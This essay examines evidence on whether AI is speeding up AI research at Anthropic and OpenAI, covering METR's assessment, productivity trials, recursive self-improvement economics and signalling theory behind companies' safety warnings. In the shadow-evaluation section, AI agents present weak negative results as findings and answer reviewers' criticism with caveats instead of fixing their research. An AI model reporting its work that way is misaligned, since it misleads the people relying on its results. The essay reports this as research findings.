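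Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It deliberately picked 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models only what had happened up to then, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

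The essay's strongest example of AI doing research independently concerned whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

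Staff estimates of their own productivity are easier to collect but less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic said the true gain was probably somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought through the biases in such a question. METR (2026) had criticized the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey used in Anthropic's February Risk Report. By October, informal polls on Slack gave a figure of 12 times. METR called those polls very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving overall at about twice the earlier rate.

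### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post, *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements and said that people still set its research priorities. The modest word "intern" describes this division of labour better than "leads" does.

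Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. That proportion excludes failed tasks. At a hypothetical success rate of 70 per cent, for example, agents would complete fewer than 35 per cent of such tasks alone. These tasks are also shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and longer tasks usually give an agent more chances to go wrong. But a person who spends five minutes correcting a day's work still saves most of a day, so the measure can understate the benefit of agents as well as their dependence on people.

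### From activity to research speed

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of its models, that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its production code. But the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Suppose that researchers spend 40 per cent of their time coding and 60 per cent on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 60 hours plus 4 hours. The whole runs

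1 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times faster.

If coding took no time, the project would still need 60 of its 100 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 100 / 60 = 1.67. This limit is called Amdahl's law in computing, and Anthropic's essay cites it. The company has already run into one example, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

The limit depends on how much of the work was coding in the first place:

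| Share of research time spent coding before AI | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 45 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.59 | 5.00 |

Faster coding alone can more than double the speed of research only if coding took up more than half of the research time. Modest help with the other tasks matters more than further gains in coding. In the example with 40 per cent coding, if AI also made everything else 1.3 times faster, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.56 to 1.99. Investors would therefore learn more from evidence that Claude can choose experiments well than from another rise in the code figures.

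This simple model assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before. That assumption is inconsistent with Anthropic's figures, because under a fixed mix code volume could grow no faster than research, and code volume has grown 45-fold. People must be using code that is now easy to produce for work they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Researchers can also run more experiments for each idea, which may improve their choices even if no single project finishes sooner.

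Kwa used a standard formula from economics to estimate how much such changes raise researchers' productivity. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that each line of code is as useful as it used to be. Research output per person then grows by a factor equal to the square root of the increase in code, so 8 times the code makes a researcher about 2.83 times as productive. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work.

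The assumption about the value of each line is weaker. In a METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and Kwa gives examples of elaborate tools that his colleagues would never have bothered to write by hand. His estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 after he corrects for wordier code and for AI helping less with the most important code. His best guess for Anthropic is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

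A researcher who is 2.5 times as productive still has to wait for chips, because experiments share limited computing capacity with model training and customer use. Anthropic says its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research depends on people's productivity to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. With computing held constant, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make research only 1.77 times faster. To double its speed, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

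By the same formulas, the third-quarter figure of 45 times as much code implies that a researcher is 6.7 times as productive and that research runs about 2.8 times as fast. Even this result assumes that each line is worth as much as one from 2024, which is doubtful after so steep a rise. The exponents are also estimates, and a company limited more by chips than by ideas would gain less.

More computing power speeds up research even without help from AI. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which under the same rule makes research about 1.6 times faster each year. A company can therefore truthfully report that its models are improving faster and that its AI is doing more of the work, although much of the improvement comes from additional chips.

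Anthropic could narrow these ranges by publishing the share of time its researchers spend on coding now and the share they spent before AI. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

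## What outside studies find about AI and research speed

Most outside research on how much AI speeds up work concerns programmers, because their output is easy to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people finished short, isolated programming tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI. Results on real projects vary much more, and few outsiders have studied AI research itself.

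### Programmers on real projects

The best-known trial found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial for METR in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

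The trial was small. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 2 to 40 per cent slower, according to a participant who blogs as Domenic. The trial is also poor evidence about the tools of late 2026, but its finding about people's beliefs is still useful, because the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by 39 percentage points. Anthropic's staff may be better judges, but their estimate that AI makes them 12 times as productive is also a self-assessment.

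METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it judged the data unreliable because more and more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI (METR, 2026). If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the average gain. Any trial that requires developers to do some work without AI now has this problem, and it gets worse as the tools improve.

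A survey avoids that problem but depends on people's estimates of their own productivity. METR (2026) ran one in the spring that asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced. The answers can differ widely, since someone who finishes five small jobs in the time one used to take may have gained little value from four of them. METR calls surveys cheap to run but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

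He and colleagues used company records instead. A mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software gave them data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To account for trends that affected everyone, they used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison. They could not just compare users with non-users, because early adopters were already far more productive before they used AI.

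Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The firm approached its target only in April 2026, ten months after the order. Under the strictest controls for events that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was 1.5-fold. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Newer code benefited most, and the oldest code barely benefited at all.

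With more code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the firm later had to undo or fix did not rise. He and colleagues caution that developers chose for themselves when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, and that a count of pull requests becomes less informative once staff know it is a target. They treat the result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average because the firm placed no limit on spending on AI tools.

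By the end of the study the firm labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI, close to the share that Anthropic reports for its own code. The firm's output per developer had roughly doubled, whereas Anthropic's code per engineer had grown 45-fold. The units differ, since a pull request can contain any number of lines, and Anthropic's staff have stronger models and run more agents. Still, the firm used AI for nearly all its coding and only doubled its output, so a 90 per cent share is not evidence of a larger gain.

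*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found a decline in human review, in a much larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of them showed traces of AI. The share made with AI is probably higher, because much AI use leaves no trace. Human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines over time on every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI. A company that saves time on review now may lose time later if nobody understands the code well enough to repair it.

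In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure and still badly mislead investors about how much more software it releases.

### Agents on research problems

Many tests of AI as a researcher give it a number to improve, as Anthropic's code speed-up test does. METR ran a harder test of this kind on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. It then had six AI models work on already highly optimised code from March 2026, with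 budgets of up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four percentage points of improvement. The Decoder reported that the agents made only small contributions.

Claude's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test began from code with far more left to improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to an apple-picking robot. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it picks a lot of fruit at first and then stops, leaving the rest to people. The company Prime Intellect reports a better result, in which agents running a large automated search beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. Agents may therefore get further when someone pays for many more attempts.

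Researchers also have to decide what to try, what would count as an answer and when to give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these skills in AI agents using "shadow evaluations". They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, further credit for chips and full access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would grade a conference submission.

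The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of their papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research.

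Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own approach to defend and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They planned further tests on newer models. Their result is good evidence that in mid-2026 a leading model could build and run experiments much better than it could judge them.

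In July 2026 OpenAI advertised to customers that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. This claim is consistent with the shadow evaluations, because people can set the goal of such work in advance and check the result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI left the episode out of the model's 81-page system card, which outsiders use to assess risk.

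### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff have seen more of an AI company's research records than any other outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing and headcount figures, and records of AI use. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic removed.

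The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to Globaia, a website that charts data on AI. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

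When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Part of the difference could come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. For example, if the industry's best models gain 15 points a year, a company that starts the year 8 points behind them and ends it level has gained 23 points. It appears to have sped up by half, although the industry is moving no faster. The lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the leaders in 2025, but it is too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

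METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve the acceleration by growing its training compute faster. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the gain, perhaps 80 per cent, but stresses that this is uncertain. From these figures the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, concluded that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a multiple called the AI-attributable acceleration. Raising the overall pace (2) to the power of AI's share (0.8) gives about the same result, 1.74. The table applies this rule to METR's other figures and to a smaller share for AI.

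| Overall pace compared with before October 2025 | Acceleration from AI if its share is 80% | Acceleration from AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, near the low end of METR's judgement | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4, with other companies' models included | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 1.9, Anthropic's models alone | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| 3, near the high end of METR's judgement | 2.41 | 1.73 |

No result in the table comes close to the 8-, 12- or 45-fold figures from inside Anthropic, but even a lasting 1.3-fold gain would matter a great deal to a company competing with rivals.

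According to Infobae, METR gave two reasons its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. The first concern fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents failed at the parts of research that benchmarks rarely test. It also fits METR's interviews, in which staff said AI mostly helps researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though some saw "signs of life".

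NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence. METR also ran the 2025 programming trial, the survey and the NanoGPT test, so much of what outsiders know depends on one group's methods and judgement.

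### The pace of the whole field

If AI is speeding up research across the industry, the best models should be improving faster than before. Outsiders can test this without access to any company by using Epoch AI's index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, sped up by about 40 per cent later that year. These changes came as companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and trained them more heavily by trial and reward. Because the changes came before the agents that now do much of the companies' coding, AI-run research would have to show up as a second acceleration.

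No second acceleration had appeared by September 2026, when Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. That was a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia, which raises the rate since GPT-5 to about 19 points a year, above the trend. But Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November, and refitting the index can move older scores by a few points. A single model can also be a lucky outlier. Todd faced the same difficulty with Claude Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, when Mythos was a single striking result and no later results were available.

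The index is also an imperfect guide to whether a model can do a job. On 17 November Epoch AI published a test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

OpenAI has published a more direct measure, a chart of its models' performance on real research tasks. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the chart was essentially flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models improved on benchmarks but not at the company's own research, at least on the tasks it chose to plot. Gains elsewhere are still possible, and METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence against generalizing from OpenAI's chart.

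### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Investors who pay for a lead that renews itself need each improvement to bring enough further improvement to keep the process going. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR with seven other economists, examines how strong this feedback is. The paper does not use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback at all, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the paper.

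A simplified example shows why the strength of this feedback matters. Suppose AI's help raises a model's score by 10 points, and each gain leads to another half as large. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and add up to 20. If each gain is instead 0.9 times the one before, the total is 100. If each is at least as large as the one before, the acceleration sustains itself. A company that measured only the first two gains, with a modest error, could not tell a ratio of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

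Cunningham and Whitfill say the hardest effect to estimate is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Progress could also stall for lack of data, computing power or experiments, but they found none of these arguments overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose" and ask companies to publish more of the data that would make them more precise.

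The results at Anthropic fit a single jump in the speed of progress about as well as a loop in which the speed keeps rising. After a single jump, 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old pace. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project's model of a loop gives four to five years of such progress in 2027. The scores since October 2025 cover only one year, which is too short to show whether progress is still accelerating.

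### What outsiders cannot see

Published studies describe models older than the ones the companies now have. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and the shadow evaluations mainly tested a model released in May. This delay changes the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR obtained 1.9, largely because it included newer, unreleased models.

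A real speed-up in research also takes months to become visible, because a company must build a discovery into a training run, test the resulting model and release it. Slow public progress today may therefore come from last year's methods. This argument has a weakness, since a company can always say that the evidence will come with the next model, but it becomes testable when the company gives a date by which the gain should appear.

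In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside a few companies, so he favours giving evaluators more access. He accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that helping rivals go faster would increase the danger.

Some evidence supports him. Outside forecasters had expected less than METR found. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Three months before METR published, even the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's authors had put the chance of such a fast pace below 4 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that models' hacking skills were rising faster in 2026 than its earlier trend. But a rise in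 one skill may reflect training aimed at that skill, so it is weaker evidence of faster research in general.

### Which claims the studies support

The studies support the claims that AI now does much of the engineering in AI research and that people who use it heavily produce more code. METR's assessment makes it likely that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress on tasks with clear answers. The speedup could be as small as a fifth, or progress could be more than twice as fast. Nobody outside Anthropic can check that estimate while most of the evidence is secret, and outsiders have published nothing comparable about OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceX.

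The studies do not support treating growth in code, or staff estimates of their own productivity, as a measure of growth in research speed. They also do not support the claim that current models can carry out a research project of publishable quality when given only a question. It is still unclear whether the gains from AI already lead to further gains. METR could not establish this with eleven weeks of access, so anyone who buys Anthropic's shares because they expect its lead to sustain itself is betting that it is true.

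## How a safety warning can raise a company's standing

Outsiders can check little of what happens inside an AI company, so they look for clues in its warnings. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release is also calling it powerful, because a weak model could not do much damage. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities and offered it to a chosen group of technology partners. Those same abilities make the model very attractive to a firm that wants to find the flaws in its own software. Critics conclude that such warnings are a form of advertising. Economists have studied for decades when a listener should believe a speaker who gains from being believed.

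### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct effect on the speaker, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. It finds that when the two want different things, the sender can credibly give only a rough report.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The public wants an accurate estimate. The company wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high, because fear makes the model look impressive. If the public believed exact scores, the company would add 10 to each one. The public would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and exact scores would soon be uninformative.

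A company that wants the public to overestimate its model's score by 10 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, can still credibly report whether the score is above or below 30. The public will then estimate 65 or 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company whose model scores exactly 30 wants the public to estimate 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either report. Above 30 it prefers to report "high", and below 30 it prefers "low". If the company wanted an estimate 25 or more points too high, even this rough report would not be credible, and the public would learn nothing from it.

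Crawford and Sobel concluded that messages tell the receiver more when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang tested this in the laboratory in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006). Their subjects conveyed less when interests diverged, but they told more of the truth than the theory predicted. Most people seem to dislike lying even when they would gain from it, although students playing for small sums face less temptation than executives preparing a share sale.

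AI companies also speak to several audiences at once. A company may want investors to overestimate its model and regulators to underestimate the danger. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) showed that a public statement can be more believable than a private one, because a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other. An AI company that exaggerates a danger to impress fund managers risks attracting new laws.

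### What a warning costs

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how someone can prove a claim that anybody could make. Employers cannot see which applicants are able, and every applicant claims to be. Suppose that a qualification raises pay by 1 unit, and that the effort of getting it is equivalent to losing 0.75 units for an able person and 1.5 for a less able person. Only the able person gains by getting it, so the qualification identifies able people even if the course teaches them nothing. This is a costly signal, an action that is informative because the effort or expense would outweigh the benefit for someone whose claim was false. An expense that both kinds of applicant could bear equally well would not help the employer tell them apart.

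For AI, suppose that a listener gives a 30 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a company with a dangerous model warns 90 per cent of the time. If warnings are cheap, a company with a harmless model might warn 60 per cent of the time. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 39 per cent.

If false warnings are costly, so that only 10 per cent of companies with harmless models give one, the chance rises to

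0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 79 per cent.

A customer or investor cares more about whether the model is powerful than whether it is dangerous. Suppose that all dangerous models and half of the harmless ones are powerful. Before any warning, the chance that the model is powerful is 30 + 35 = 65 per cent. The last column of the table shows how a warning changes that chance.

| How often companies with harmless models warn | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence | Chance that the model is powerful after a warning |
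|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% | 65% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% | 70% |
| 10% | 79% | 5% | 90% |

A more believable warning about a model is also a better advertisement for it. So although evidence that a company gave up a lot to issue a warning makes the warning more likely to be true, it does not show that the warning was bad for business.

Whether companies with harmless models raise false alarms depends on how much an alarm costs them. Suppose a warning followed by a long delay improves a company's reputation enough to bring in $200 million of later business, but the delay loses it $300 million of sales. If its model is harmless, the company ends up $100 million worse off, so it stays quiet. If its model is dangerous, the company also avoids, say, $250 million of expected lawsuits and repairs, and ends up $150 million better off. Now suppose the company only restricts access for a few weeks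 and loses $100 million of sales. If the warning still brings in $200 million, a false alarm earns $100 million, and companies with harmless models will raise one too.

A listener should therefore ask how much revenue the company gave up through a delay or restriction, how much it spent on safeguards, and whether it accepted regulation that limits its own products. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the central difficulty "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. It also warns that bad incentives change what signals mean over time. This could happen to restricted releases if customers come to expect one with every major model.

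Most real warnings carry some risk for the speaker, but not a large one. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) models speakers who use several channels at once, some of which penalize misreporting. An executive risks little by exaggerating on a podcast, but a false sentence in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit. If Anthropic's warnings were mainly meant to impress investors, the strongest ones would probably appear in its prospectus. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering faults. He also thinks it understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. The company apparently expected these subjects to worry buyers of its shares, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that its warnings are advertising.

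Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, had the opposite impression and called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both readings can be right, because Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what Anthropic says elsewhere, while Nolan compared it with what other companies tell investors.

### When a company says nothing

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, also by Kartik, contrasts this approach with Crawford and Sobel's, in which speakers can lie without penalty. Suppose inspectors grade every restaurant from 1 to 10 and each restaurant decides whether to post its grade. A restaurant with a 10 will post it. Customers then assume that a restaurant with no posted grade has a 9 at best, so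 those with a 9 post theirs as well. This continues until only the worst restaurants post nothing, so customers can treat a missing grade as bad news.

The process fails if customers do not know that a grade exists. This is often the case in AI, where outsiders may not know which tests a company ran. People also infer less from silence than the theory predicts. When Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders with poor results tended to withhold them, and receivers were not suspicious enough when they did.

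If a company says nothing about a model's hacking skills, a regulator may suspect that it did not look for them, while an investor may conclude that the model has none worth mentioning. In the table, silence lowers the estimated chance of danger from 30 per cent to 10 or 5 per cent, and the estimate of the model's power also falls. If leading companies routinely warn about their best models, a rival that releases a model without a warning can appear to have fallen behind, which gives it a reason to find something to warn about.

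### Costly signals from AI companies

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals more broadly than Spence did, including promises that cost the speaker something only if broken. Their four kinds of cost come from the international relations literature, where the political scientist Kai Quek set them out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The table gives the report's AI examples, with a reason why each signal might be less informative to outsiders than it seems.

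| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example for AI | Why it may prove little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test its models | Breaking the promise may cost little |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Large investments in testing facilities | The company may need them anyway |
| Installment costs | Bit by bit, for as long as it keeps the commitment | Continued verification of AI systems | Outsiders may not see when it stops paying |
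| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn the money back | Research into models that people can interpret | The research may also improve the product |

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET paper co-written by Helen Toner, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's public signals about safety. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023 that openly discussed the model's dangers. According to the paper, the card did little to show commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and gave up possible revenue by waiting. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had little personal reason to favour its rival.

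Anthropic's delay was probably a costly signal, since a young company could have used the customers and publicity. But the delay did not prevent the rush, and a reputation for restraint has since become valuable to Anthropic. CSET cautions that companies may think about such costs differently from governments. A company may treat a few months' lost sales as a marketing expense, while a government that backs down from a threat can lose an ally's trust for years.

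Promises have been weaker evidence. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $183 billion and had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion. Sales growth explains most of that rise, but investors clearly did not punish the company much for the change. If investors react so little to a broken promise, making one does not constrain the company much. The blogger refuses to call the warnings marketing, because that is a claim about intentions, which dates cannot prove.

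### The marketing charge

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. He mainly criticized academics and journalists, who can gain attention by calling a technology terrifying without checking whether it works. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI and the people selling it, and said that those who warn a technology could ruin us are usually "selling something".

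New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made a similar case in 2023. So did Emily Bender and Alex Hanna in their book *The AI Con*. KQED discussed it in a programme on AI hype that began with "p(doom)", the probability a person gives to AI destroying humanity. Amodei has put his at between 10 and 25 per cent.

Criti-hype is a good reason to check a warning, but it cannot show that the warning is false, because a company with a dangerous model would give much the same warning and gain much the same attention. Vinsel's argument is strongest against fears about abilities that nobody has demonstrated, and weaker once outsiders can test the model.

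Some of the sharpest accusations come from inside the industry. In April 2026 Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people that a bomb is about to fall on them and then selling them a shelter. Five months later he himself was warning about the chance of AI killing everybody. He may have been sincere both times, since a person can fear AI in general and also think a rival has exaggerated the danger of one model.

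Others see these warnings as a bid for regulation that would burden competitors. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends the rules in its own favour.

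A month later Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that he was "being played". LeCun argued that the companies issuing such warnings wanted laws that would eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

These critics also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies build AI, Meta had given away its main models, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same customers. Listeners have the same reason to discount a reassurance as a warning when the speaker profits from being believed.

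The regulatory charge rests on a real economic mechanism, since a large company can favour a rule that costs it money if the rule costs smaller competitors relatively more. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is a tenth of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales, while Anthropic takes in that much in about half an hour at its October rate.

### The replies

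In the summer of 2025, Amodei denied ever saying that only Anthropic should build AI, and called Huang's account a bad-faith distortion. In October he answered Sacks in a public statement, pointing out that SB 53, a California law on the safety of the most advanced models that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but a weaker answer to LeCun, because a large company that gives its models away would still have to comply.

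Another reply is that the warnings have brought Anthropic trouble with the government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus says its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic told investors that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It said it still expected to support political groups and take public positions. In September, Donald Trump had mocked Amodei on social media as a "perfect little angel".

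If warnings were meant to win over regulators, that plan had gone badly by October 2026. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and told investors that export controls on its products might return. But a prospectus's list of risks is weak evidence by itself, because companies have legal reasons to include anything that might go wrong.

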